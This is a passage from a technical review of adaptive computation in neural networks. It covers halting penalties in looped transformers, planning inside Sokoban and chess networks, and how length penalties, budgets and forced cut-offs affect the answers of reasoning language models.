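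Zhu and colleagues also compared the smaller model's answers at different loops. The model had to decide whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora meant the same thing. Loops 2 and 3 gave the same answer on 551 pairs, and loops 2 and 4 on only 361. From loop 4 onwards, successive loops nearly always gave the same answer.

Agreement of 36% is low for a yes-or-no question, since two independent coin tosses agree half the time. This may be because the model's overall bias toward one answer changed. If it output "yes" for 80% of the pairs at loop 2 and 20% at loop 4, and the answers were otherwise unrelated, the two loops would agree on 32% of pairs. The later loops would then have changed many answers without processing each pair more thoroughly.

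Loops 2 and 4 disagree on 63.9% of pairs, which also limits how accurate they can be. When two yes-or-no answers disagree, exactly one is right, so even if both loops were right whenever they agreed, their average accuracy would be 36.1% + 63.9%/2, or about 68%. At least one of them therefore does rather poorly on this task.

Zhu and colleagues take the disagreement as evidence that the later loops help determine the answer instead of justifying one that is already settled. They found that simple probes could not reliably predict the answer at the end of a loop from the state at the end of the previous loop, but could from states within the loop itself. This is good evidence that the later loops affect the answer, but not that they improve it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that neither training stage guarantees a lower loss with each additional loop.

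### A penalty that left later loops idle

Mishra and colleagues found more direct evidence that a halting penalty can change what a network computes. They trained small versions of Ouro from scratch, with 160 million parameters and up to four loops. At first they kept the penalty's weight at β = 0.1, one of the values used for Ouro, throughout training. The resulting model did nearly all its work in the first loop, which changed the state a lot, while the other three barely changed it.

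The later loops were still available but did almost nothing, so the network was not stopping sooner. The penalty applied to departures from a prior that put some probability on every loop, not to time spent. A network with idle later loops can easily satisfy such a penalty, because if every loop gives the same answer, the gate can match the prior exactly without making the average answer any worse.

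Leaving loops idle was probably not the best solution under this objective. With a uniform prior, a gate that always stops at the same loop incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, so later loops are worth using if they lower the loss by more than that. In Logan's 57-million-parameter model, the later loops lowered it by 0.60. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty took effect too early, before the network had learned to model language well.

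Their next attempts support this explanation. They trained without the penalty for 500 million tokens and then raised β to 0.1 over the next 500 million, but the later loops went idle as soon as the increase began. They avoided the problem by raising β much more gradually, to 0.01 over the first 5 billion tokens, to 0.02 by 10 billion and to 0.05 by 20 billion.

A fixed penalty doesn't always have this effect. Zhu and colleagues used β = 0.1 in the first part of Ouro's training and didn't mention phasing it in, yet Ouro's later loops are clearly useful. Mishra and colleagues had also removed a normalisation step between loops, and their models were far smaller. Their result shows that a halting penalty can lead to a different computation, but it is unclear how often this happens.

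### One prior per token or one per batch

Mishra and colleagues also criticised Ouro's penalty for treating every token alike. In the published Ouro models, almost all tokens exit after two or three loops, depending on the threshold, and practically none exit after one. Most tokens also exit at the same loop as the token before them, so a comma gets about as much computation as a difficult word.

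A batch-wide penalty replaced the per-token one. It compares the prior with the average exit distribution over all tokens in a training batch. Suppose the prior is uniform over four loops, and four tokens always exit at loops 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. Their average distribution matches the prior, so the batch-wide penalty is zero. The per-token penalty would be 0.14 for each token at β = 0.1, because each token always exits at the same loop.

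In the 160-million-parameter models, the batch-wide penalty led to more varied exits. With one of the priors, neighbouring tokens exited at least two loops apart 19% of the time, compared with 0.2% under the per-token penalty, though the average number of loops was about three under both penalties. Commas, spaces and predictable words tended to exit early.

This improvement has a drawback if the model may be interrupted. When a token always exits at loop 4, its loop-1 answer gets no training, so the batch-wide penalty encourages a self-terminating procedure. The per-token penalty keeps some probability on every loop for every token, which is closer to training for a random deadline. Mishra and colleagues complain that it forces the model "to optimize all depths for all tokens". That extra training is wasted if the gate always decides when to stop, but users need it when something outside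 the model sets the deadline.

The size of this effect is not yet known. The per-token models also put most of their exit probability on loops 3 and 4, so their first answers may have had little training too. Mishra and colleagues compared the perplexity after all four loops with the perplexity at each token's own exit. Stopping every token after loop 1, and then after loop 2, would test the prediction directly.

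Training for real early exits did change how the batch-wide model behaved. In every other training step, tokens stopped at sampled exits, and later tokens read the states they left behind. Afterwards, the model predicted text better when each token stopped at its own exit than when every token ran for the full four loops, which now matched its training less closely.

### Learned halting at its extremes

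The older ACT method, which averages over steps and adds a ponder cost, has often been hard to train. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) used it in a small network that applies one transformer layer up to 18 times to very hard Sudoku puzzles. The network also has a few extra positions for storing intermediate results. The table gives results with 16 such positions.

| Ponder cost | Average steps | Puzzles solved |
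|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4–18.0 | 56.9% |
| 0.001 from the start | 3.7 | 3.8% |
| 0.001, phased in over 20,000 training steps | 11.4 | 57.0% |

Without a ponder cost, the network ran close to the maximum number of steps. Applying the full cost immediately made it stop after about four steps, when it could solve almost nothing, although that result comes from a single run. Phasing in the cost preserved accuracy and cut the number of steps by about a third.

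The saving could have come from stopping the same computation sooner. Without a penalty, training doesn't push a network to stop early, so the unpenalised network may have finished most puzzles by step 11 and kept running. Forcing it to exit at that step would show whether it had. Another of Sapunov's tests suggests that the penalty changed more than the stopping time. When the network trained with a gradual ponder cost ran for 36 steps, twice its training maximum, it solved 66% of puzzles, up from 52% at 18 steps. Other networks gained only four to six percentage points from extra steps.

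Early halting can also occur without any penalty for computation. In a separate set of runs, Sapunov set the ponder cost to zero and initialised the gate so that its stopping probability was about 50% at each step. Six of the ten networks with storage positions never solved more than 8% of puzzles. They stopped after two steps at first and never learned to use many more. Starting with a stopping probability of about 5% fixed this for networks with 8 to 32 storage positions.

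A gate that works on the training problems may still fail on harder ones. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained networks to decide whether a path leads from one point in a graph to another. Each step could pass information along only one link, and the training paths had up to five links. A network with ACT solved almost all problems with six links, but its accuracy fell to chance at eight. It averaged about 3 steps at the two endpoints for one link and only about 4.5 for eight to twelve links.

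A similar network that let users set the number of steps solved paths of up to eight links when given enough steps. The endpoint figures slightly understate how far information travels, because other points in the graph can keep passing it along after an endpoint has stopped. Still, the ACT network clearly did not add enough steps as the problem got harder. The two networks also combine states from step to step differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the failure the ponder cost caused.

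Some tests of learned halting can't reveal anytime structure. Banino and colleagues tested PonderNet on parity, where a partly finished count is useless whatever the training rewards. Success on parity shows that a network can learn when to stop, but not whether its training encourages useful partial answers. Majority questions would be a better test of that.

### The missing control

Ouro is hard to interpret mainly because its developers introduced per-step losses and the halting penalty together. Ouro gives usable answers after two loops, while Nanbeige, which its developers did not equip for early exits, produces nonsense after one of its two loops. The halting penalty may not explain this difference. Bae and colleagues obtained good early answers from two-loop models with per-step losses and no halting penalty, so scoring each loop may be enough.

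Per-step losses alone can also change the algorithm. On the graph problems, Chen compared networks trained only on their final answer with networks trained partly or wholly on their answer at every step. Neither group had a halting penalty. The networks trained only on final answers solved 84% of problems with ten links. Giving even a tenth of the weight to per-step losses reduced this to 50%, which is chance.

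The same change raised accuracy after one step from 50% to 69% on paths with twelve links, even though no information could have travelled the length of the path by then. Chen suggests that the networks had learned to guess from clues such as the number of links in the graph. A forced-exit test would count these guesses as useful early answers, although the training that produced them had damaged the networks' ability to follow long paths.

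Mishra and colleagues' experiments with β come closer to isolating the penalty's effect, since they changed only its weight in the objective. But the penalty also moves exit probability between loops, which changes how much training each answer gets. It can also affect the network through the state that the gate and the readout share, since training the gate changes the layers that produce that state.

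Training a matched pair of networks could separate these effects. The first would have a gate and a halting penalty, and researchers would record its exit probabilities for every token throughout training. The second would have neither, but would start from the same parameters and train on the same text in the same order. The recorded probabilities would serve as fixed weights on its per-step losses. Researchers would then test both networks with forced exits at every step.

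If their accuracy curves matched, the penalty would have worked by setting how much training each answer received. If the curves differed, training the gate would have changed the computation in some other way. A third network, with the same weights for every token, would show whether adapting the exits to each token makes early answers worse on hard inputs. Mishra and colleagues' 160-million-parameter models are small enough to make this comparison practical. Repeating it with a penalty on time alone would test the kind of penalty people usually assume when they argue about speed.

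## What does an interrupted inner search return?

Forced exits show how good a network's early answers are, but not why. If the network runs an inner search, the result of stopping early depends largely on the form of that search. The result may be a weaker answer than the search would have found later, no answer, an intermediate step that looks like an answer, or a complete answer that the search has not finished checking.

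### One delivery, five searches

Suppose a courier has to drive from a depot S to a hospital G and plans the route before leaving. The town has three sets of one-way streets.

- The ring road, S → B → G, takes 30 minutes.
- The back streets, S → C → H → J → K → L → G, take 18 minutes.
- The riverside streets, S → A → D → E → F, end at the river opposite the hospital. As the crow flies, A is closer to the hospital than B or C.

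Until last week there was also a 15-minute route, S → C → H → M → N → G, but the bridge from N to G is now closed. One unit of work adds one street to a plan or checks one street, and the courier must leave after four units.

| Form of search | What it has after four units | First move |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best complete route | Ring road, 30 minutes | B |
| Depth-first | S → A → D → E → F | A (a dead end) |
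| Backward chaining | H → J → K → L → G | none |
| Iterative deepening | All one-street plans | none, or A if judged by distance |
| Proposing, then checking | Bridge route, four of its five streets checked | C |

The search that keeps the best route works through a list of complete routes, starting with those that use the fewest streets, and adds up the driving time for each. After two units it has scored the ring road, so from then on it can return a usable but slow route.

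This search has the advantage of starting with a list of complete routes. Hansen and Zhou (2011), in *Anytime Heuristic Search*, show how to search without one. They modify A*, a standard algorithm that always extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Giving the estimate extra weight makes the search head more directly for the goal and find a passable plan quickly. It then keeps searching and replaces that plan whenever it finds a better one. *Rectangle Search* (2023) gets a similar result by considering more and longer partial plans over time.

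Such a search can also calculate how far its current plan might be from the best one. *Evaluating Anytime Algorithms for Learning Optimal Bayesian Networks* (2013) describes the calculation. If the estimates never exceed the true remaining time, no unfinished plan can end up taking less time than the lowest unweighted sum of time so far and estimated time remaining. If that sum is 15 minutes and the current plan takes 30, the current plan takes at most twice as long as necessary.

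Depth-first search extends a single plan and backs up when it gets stuck. Here it tries A first, because A looks closest, and uses all four units on the way to the river. The planner then returns nothing if it reports only complete routes, or sends the courier to a dead end if it reports the first street of its current plan.

Backward chaining starts at the hospital and repeatedly adds the quickest street leading into the earliest place in its plan. It has found the last four streets of the best route, but the place it reached most recently, H, isn't next to the depot, so its plan doesn't show the courier how to leave the depot.

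Iterative deepening examines all plans that are one street long, then all plans that are two streets long, and so on. The first level takes three units and finds no route. Game-playing programs often combine this method with a score for unfinished plans, so they always have a move from the last completed level. In this town, scoring plans by distance would favour A.

The last search retrieves a complete route and then checks whether each street is open. The first four are open, and the search is cut off just before it checks the bridge. The courier gets a complete plan that fails at the bridge, its last street, although its first two streets match those of the best route.

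After two more units of work, the ranking changes. Backward chaining completes the 18-minute route, and depth-first search backs up and finds the ring road. The search that keeps its best candidate still has the ring road and won't finish scoring the back streets until unit eight. The search that checks its proposal has discovered that the bridge is closed and now has no route to return. Discovering the closure is progress, but a performance profile might show the search's answer getting worse.

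Where the table has "none", a neural network would return a guess, since its readout always gives some answer.

Networks can learn backward chaining. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) examined a six-layer model trained on 150,000 trees to find the path from a tree's root to a given goal. Each node has only one parent, so working backwards from the goal avoids the choices between branches that working forwards requires. The model starts at the goal and moves up one level per layer. If interrupted partway, it would have a node near the goal, but the readout needs one near the root. When the path is too long for its layers, the model also works backwards from several other nodes in parallel, so it can make an informed guess.

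The same difficulty arises when a model writes out its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies a version of the task in which the model first writes the path from goal to root and then reverses it, so the first move of the answer appears only after the whole backward path.

### A chain of names

Following a chain is simpler than a search because it involves no choice between alternatives, but it shows clearly how a network can return an intermediate step instead of an answer. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) took Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 24 layers, and turned the middle 12 into a block that can run repeatedly. A typical problem is to find who comes three steps after Ben, given a list of who passes to whom (Ben to Max, Max to Eve, Eve to Kai).

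At first, Shapiro trained the model with a label for every loop, so the state after loop 1 had to give Max, after loop 2 Eve, and after loop 3 Kai. Ouro's per-step losses instead compare every loop's output with the same final answer. Both methods train the readout at every loop, but only Ouro's rewards the network for reaching the final answer early.

Shapiro then trained the model for another 1,000 steps on final answers alone, without the intermediate labels. The model kept working one name at a time. On new problems of one to four steps, 625 of 640 states still gave the right name for their loop. If a three-step problem were stopped after two loops, the model would return Eve, which is the right answer for only the first two steps.

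Running too long also gives a wrong name. When Shapiro forced extra loops, 357 of 384 states gave the correct continuation of the chain, and only one stayed on the answer. A second version, with about 6 million trained parameters instead of 180 million, was even more regular. It got 636 of 640 intermediate names right, continued the chain in 380 of 384 extra loops, and never stayed on the answer.

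The model's method already produced correct final answers, so removing the labels put little pressure on it to change. The result shows that the stepwise method persists, but not that training on final answers alone would have produced it. Neither phase rewarded the model for having the final answer before the last step.

The model needs to stop at exactly the right loop to solve a problem, and Shapiro could not train it to do so. One version solved 759 of 768 problems of up to twelve steps when the number of loops was set from outside. Shapiro then froze that model and trained an extra output to choose the number of loops. Trained with the correct number as a label, this output chose correctly on 70 problems. Trained with PonderNet's objective and no such label, it always chose the maximum, which was right for the 64 longest problems.

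Some networks, such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small recurrent network for puzzles, keep their answers more reliably. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that once this model had solved a hard Sudoku, it kept the solution through all the remaining rounds of computation. But on very easy puzzles, with only one row or one cell missing, it often found the solution early and then corrupted it, remaining stable on only about 75% of them. A finished Sudoku is easy to check, so a search that tested its candidates and kept the valid one would not lose the solution.

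### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so acting on an unfinished plan can make a level unsolvable with a single wrong push.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called DRC to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards its actions earn. They gave the network neither a planning algorithm nor a model of the game. The main version runs its three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a *tick*. The network has to act after every third tick, but it carries its state over to the next move, so it can continue planning.

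Guez and colleagues made the network stand still for up to ten moves at the start of each level to test whether it could use more time. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid-shaped state, did not improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and found that six thinking steps gave a similar gain of 4.7%, while performance declined slightly beyond 16 steps. The extra time mainly prevented early mistakes. On levels that the agent solved only with thinking time, without that time it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early. The interrupted planner had returned a push that was attractive locally but blocked the rest of the solution.

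In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from the network's state which way the agent would later push a box off each square. Together, these predictions form a map of the plan. The researchers then made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the predictions became more accurate on average across 1,000 levels.

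In individual levels, Bush and colleagues saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. Sometimes the network first formed an obvious route and then replaced it with a longer one because the obvious one was blocked. The plans also controlled behaviour. By editing the last layer's state, the researchers made the agent walk a longer route in 98.8% of trials and push a box along a longer route in 80.6%.

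Probe accuracy measures how well the plan matches what the agent later does. It would also be high if the agent settled on a mistaken plan and followed it, so rising accuracy alone doesn't show that plans get better. The additional solved levels are stronger evidence of improvement.

A later paper from the same group as the thinking-time study traces the search in the network's weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found parts of the state that each represent pushing a box in one direction from a given square. The search has several stages:

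1. The network marks short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
2. With each tick, it extends these pieces by a few squares, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. At an obstacle, it produces a negative value that travels back along the path and erases it.
4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

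A search like this would have a candidate first push well before it had a complete route. The piece of path beside the box already favours a direction, but the negative value from an obstacle further on may not have propagated back yet. If the search stopped then, it would return a push that had not been checked against that obstacle. In one level with two equally good routes, both were visible after the first few ticks, and the network chose between them only during the following move.

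The network usually selects the shorter of two routes because that route's pieces connect first, not because it has compared their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer route. The search does not keep a best complete plan from the start, because it has no complete plan until a route connects.

It was at first unclear whether the network's computation counted as a search. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found no stored value for each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate and compare plans. The 2025 paper found competing routes and a mechanism that selects one of them, which is enough for an inner search even if the selection depends partly on which route forms first.

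The trained agent also sometimes deals with an unfinished plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, which changes nothing on the board but gives the network three more ticks per move. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles, most of which began in the first five moves. When a cycle started, the probes' score for the plan was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without a cycle. The score then rose by 0.96 points per move during the cycle, compared with 0.60 outside cycles. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles.

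In these cases, the network responds to an incomplete plan with a harmless move, much like the null reaction in Dean and Boddy's planner. But sometimes it needs more time and pushes prematurely instead.

A recurrent agent keeps its state between moves, so it can also spread its planning over several moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found that recurrent Sokoban agents did best with two to four layers of computation per move, while agents without recurrence benefited from more. The recurrent agents also outperformed the non-recurrent ones at every setting. Having to act early is less of a problem for a network that can resume its work, provided that the action is reversible.

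### Good moves found and dropped in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine that combines a neural network with an outside search over possible games. Its policy network, which suggests moves, is a 15-layer transformer. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied this network without the outside search, on about 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solved.

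They changed the state at one board square and one layer at a time, and measured how much this reduced the probability of the correct move. In the middle layers, the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. On average, changing it at layer 10 was equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. In later layers, the landing square of the immediate move mattered most.

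Between these stages, a component in layer 12 often passes information from the later move's square to the immediate move's square. In those puzzles, a network stopped before that layer could already contain the continuation but not yet have used it to choose a move. Jenner and colleagues' probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and considers several sequences of moves.

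Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined what the same network would play if it stopped at each layer. They adapted the logit lens so that the network's readout could turn every intermediate state into a move, then had these versions play each other. The table gives Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength, for some of the versions, with layers numbered from 0.

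| Last layer used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The rating rises at every layer, but the network makes only 40% of its total gain in the first 12 of its 15 layers. The last layer adds 598 points, and by the standard Elo formula the full network would score about 97% against the version that stops one layer earlier. The rating starts to rise steeply in layer 12, where Jenner and colleagues found the component that passes information back from the later move, although this may be a coincidence.

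The low early ratings may partly reflect the readout, which was trained only on the final state. Still, the choices themselves change from layer to layer, rather than just becoming more certain. Through the middle layers, the ranking of moves is almost unrelated to the final one. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate in two moves, the network first preferred queen moves, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the winning knight sacrifice. All the earlier choices shown would have lost.

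The network also fails some puzzles that an intermediate layer solves, which Sandmann and colleagues call *forgotten*. The full network solved 88.6% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, and their figures imply that about 450 of the rest were forgotten. That would put the oracle accuracy, the share of puzzles solved by at least one layer, at about 93%. The researchers studied 8,648 forgotten puzzles from a larger collection.

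In the larger set, the look-ahead seemed to work normally. The same squares were important, and probes still predicted the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of cases, and the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68%. In 63% of the puzzles, the correct move was still the network's choice just before the last part of the last layer.

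Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. When they altered the state at layer 13 to reduce the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles, so the preference is an important cause. With the same change, the network solved 519 more of the 10,000 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

The training target does not seem to have favoured the quiet moves. Leela's developers train the policy to match how often an outside search visits each move. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93% of its visits went to the correct move. The network had probably never seen these positions in training, and it applied a pattern that works in ordinary games.

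Stopping the network one layer early would solve many forgotten puzzles, but it would make the network a far weaker player overall. The full engine's outside search is a better solution. It plays the most visited move, can improve that choice with more time, and given enough search, finds the correct move in forgotten puzzles too. In Leela, this search, which programmers wrote around the network, has the clearest anytime structure.

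### The price of thinking in these experiments

None of these planners was trained with a halting penalty on its internal computation. Leela always uses 15 layers, and the tree-searching transformer always uses six. The Sokoban agents run a fixed number of ticks per move, and no reward depends on that number. In Shapiro's tests of the chain of names, the experimenter set the number of loops, and the PonderNet objective was applied only after the model was frozen, so it could not change how the model computed.

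The Sokoban agents were penalized indirectly for thinking, because every move reduced their reward. Guez and colleagues subtracted 0.01 per move, and Taufeeque and colleagues subtracted 0.1. With the larger penalty, six moves of pacing reduce the reward by 0.6. Placing the last box and completing the level adds 11, so pacing increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than about 5.5 percentage points. The required gain is smaller if an unsolved level would otherwise keep adding penalties until the time limit. An agent can therefore get more reward by pacing on levels where its plan is poor.

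Taufeeque and colleagues also varied this penalty by training agents that could stand still for a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1, while ordinary moves still incurred 0.1. When the penalty for standing still was lower, the agents stood still more and walked in fewer circles. The total time they spent on both stayed roughly the same, so halving the penalty did not make them compute for longer. The share of levels solved varied between 60% and 70%.

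This experiment shows how agents chose between two ways of waiting, but it did not compare how their plans formed under different penalties for internal ticks. The number of ticks was fixed, and they carried no penalty. Penalizing ticks might lead an agent to run the same search for less time, rely more on quick habits, or find a complete route sooner and improve it afterwards. The existing Sokoban and chess results are compatible with all three outcomes.

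## What happens when written reasoning is cut short?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. This text works somewhat like the state of a looped network, since each new token depends on what the model has written so far. Researchers can force an exit here too, by stopping the model partway, inserting the marker that ends its reasoning, and adding a cue such as "Final Answer" to prompt a short answer.

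Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores the answers, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. A length penalty in the score acts as a ponder cost on the text. Developers can also put a budget in the prompt, which makes the model a contract algorithm. Or they can cut the reasoning off at random points and reward the answers the model gives there, which trains it to be interruptible.

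### A budget in the prompt

In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck added the instruction "Think for n tokens" to each maths problem, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

1[correct] − 0.0003 × |n − length|,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Missing the target by 500 tokens in either direction therefore loses 0.15. A second version, L1-Max, treats n as an upper limit. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right one earns

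α(n − length) + 0.5,

kept between 0 and 1. A right answer at exactly the limit earns 0.5, and a shorter one earns more.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 problems, for 700 steps with the first reward and 120 more with the second. On maths problems, average lengths were within about 3% of the target. On four sets of problems, L1-Max scored 46.2% using an average of 720 tokens and 48.5% using 866. A model of the same size without reasoning training scored 41.0% using 752 tokens.

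The main baseline for L1 is the model it was trained from, cut off when the budget runs out. With budgets of 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher. Because this compares a finished contract run with a truncated one, it measures how much a model can gain from training to a known deadline. As with LoopFormer, it doesn't show what the model would return if someone stopped a long run early. L1 seems to plan its text around the budget, since words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in its 4,096-token responses as in its 512-token ones.

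Without special training, a budget in the prompt has little effect. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) told the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B that it had 4,000 tokens for problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Its average response shrank only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400, and its accuracy stayed at 76.1%. They also trained a copy with that instruction and a 4,000-token cap. Stating the budget in the prompt cut this copy's responses from 5,600 tokens to 2,500, but its accuracy fell from 52.2% to 38.3%. The copy had seen only one budget in training, while L1 had seen thousands, which may be why L1 follows its instructions more precisely.

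### Rewards at random cut-offs

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a model to answer from unfinished reasoning. They maximised

P(1)r(1) + … + P(m)r(m),

where r(j) is the average score of the answers at cut-off j and P(j) is the probability of that cut-off. This is the random-deadline objective from earlier, applied to text.

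Another 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 40,315 maths problems, with cut-offs at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. For each problem the model wrote eight pieces of reasoning, and at each cut-off it gave four answers of at most 128 tokens.

Each stretch of text gets credit only for answers given at later cut-offs. Suppose the cut-offs are equally likely and the answers are right from 4,000 tokens onwards. The first 4,000 tokens then get a credit of 0.75, the next 2,000 get 0.5, and the last 2,000 get 0.25. Training also subtracts a baseline that rises with the scores at earlier cut-offs, which further reduces the credit for text written after the right answer is available. The model learned to write shorter reasoning even though training included no explicit penalty for length.

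The next table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems. The middle column is the average over 32 cut-offs, one every 250 tokens.

| Training | At 8,000 tokens | Average over cut-offs | Average ÷ final |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.6% | 39.8% | 87% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% | 85% |
| New method, reasoning rewarded at 8,000 only | 52.7% | 44.9% | 85% |
| New method, reasoning rewarded equally at all four | 52.5% | 46.0% | 88% |

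The starting model was already fairly interruptible. Ordinary GRPO improved its early answers, but improved its final answers more. The full method raised the average over cut-offs by 3.0 points compared with GRPO. A version without any reward for reaching answers early achieved 1.9 points of that gain. In that version, Qi and colleagues still trained the model to answer from reasoning cut at all four cut-offs and used their improved baseline. Rewarding the reasoning itself at all four cut-offs added the other 1.1 points and lowered final accuracy by 0.2 points.

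The opposite happened in Bae and colleagues' looped model, where a new readout helped much less than changing the computation. This may be because unfinished text is easier to read than an unfinished hidden state. The comparison is rough, though, because Qi and colleagues' model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its answers, so training one can change the other.

### A charge on length alone

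The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token, for a reward of

1[correct] − λ × length.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tests a length penalty of λ = 0.005 per token on a model with one billion parameters. On school maths problems, the average response shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By these figures, the average reward, which is accuracy minus the penalty, rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, even though the model lost about a third of its accuracy.

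Gentler penalties can shorten responses without this loss. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), training with a penalty on total length cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response from 9,988 tokens to 5,146, while accuracy on six tests went from 42.3% to 42.6%. The trained model is still a self-terminating procedure that finishes sooner, and these figures don't measure the accuracy of its partial answers.

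In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) tracked the probability that a seven-billion-parameter model gave to the start of the right answer as it reasoned. In responses where this probability became high, it typically did so after about 1,650 tokens, but the model kept writing until about 3,700. A length penalty shortened the average response by 5.9% but did not change the 1,650-token point, and the median response got 7.7% longer. The reduction came from the longest responses, especially those in which the model had reached high confidence in the right answer and then abandoned it. The penalty therefore seems to stop the same computation sooner, and only in the worst cases. Jayabahu and Adeleke attribute this to the reward, which is one number for thousands of tokens and so provides little information about where to stop.

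Stronger training can do more than that. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026) multiplied the reward for a right answer by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the response passes a budget stated in the prompt. They then forced the model to answer at several cut-offs on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | Up to 32,000, not forced |
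|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before length training | 34% | 57% | 73% | 83% | 95% |
| After length training | 62% | 78% | 85% | 90% | 92% |

The trained model is much better at every early cut-off and slightly worse without one. But its responses are about 2.4 times shorter, so many more of them have finished by 1,000 tokens and don't need a forced answer. Its advantage at early cut-offs could therefore come from faster completion, better partial answers or both. Scoring the two models only on problems where the cut interrupts both would help separate these explanations. The training prompts also included budgets, which makes the model partly a contract algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a length penalty.

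Qi and colleagues ran a closer comparison as a side experiment, training models with two length penalties and scoring them at the same forced cut-offs as their own models. One penalty gave a correct answer a reward of 1 − 0.2 × length/8,000, so a 2,000-token solution earned 0.95 and an 8,000-token one earned 0.8. Both penalties shortened the reasoning, but they also reduced performance and made training unstable.

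### A cap that changes the model

Developers often cap response length during training just to save computation, and a response that hits the cap without an answer scores zero. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses the same rule specifically to shorten reasoning. Zavidnyi and colleagues studied the rule's side effects by training Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of 8,000 tokens and testing it on AIME with budgets up to 64,000. In the table, unfinished responses count as wrong except in the row with forced answers.

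| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Original, forced to answer | 9.4% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 69.4% | 79.4% |
| Trained with the cap | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Trained with forced answers at the cap | 0.1% | 7.0% | 31.6% | 66.1% | 77.2% |

At 8,000 tokens, the capped model beats the original's forced answers by almost 29 points, so it has learned to reach right answers in less text as well as to stop in time. Its accuracy then levels off, and at 64,000 tokens it is 22 points below the original's. The capped model's measured accuracy at 4,000 tokens is a lower bound, because Zavidnyi and colleagues didn't force answers from it when it was unfinished.

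Researchers tried to restore the lost ability of a model trained with a 4,000-token cap by removing its final answer, adding the word "Wait" and letting it continue, up to four times. Accuracy on AIME at the largest budget didn't change. The researchers take this as evidence that training compressed the model's reasoning instead of just teaching it to stop early. This evidence is fairly weak, since the model wrote only about 2,600 extra tokens, while the original model uses over 27,000 on average.

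The last row of the table seems to contradict Qi and colleagues. When training forced an answer from each response that reached the cap, instead of giving it zero reward, the model kept its accuracy at large budgets but gained nothing at 8,000 tokens. However, the test counted unfinished responses as wrong, so it couldn't detect any improvement in the model's interrupted answers. Training this way also reduces the pressure on a model to finish by itself. Forcing answers at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens would be a fairer test.

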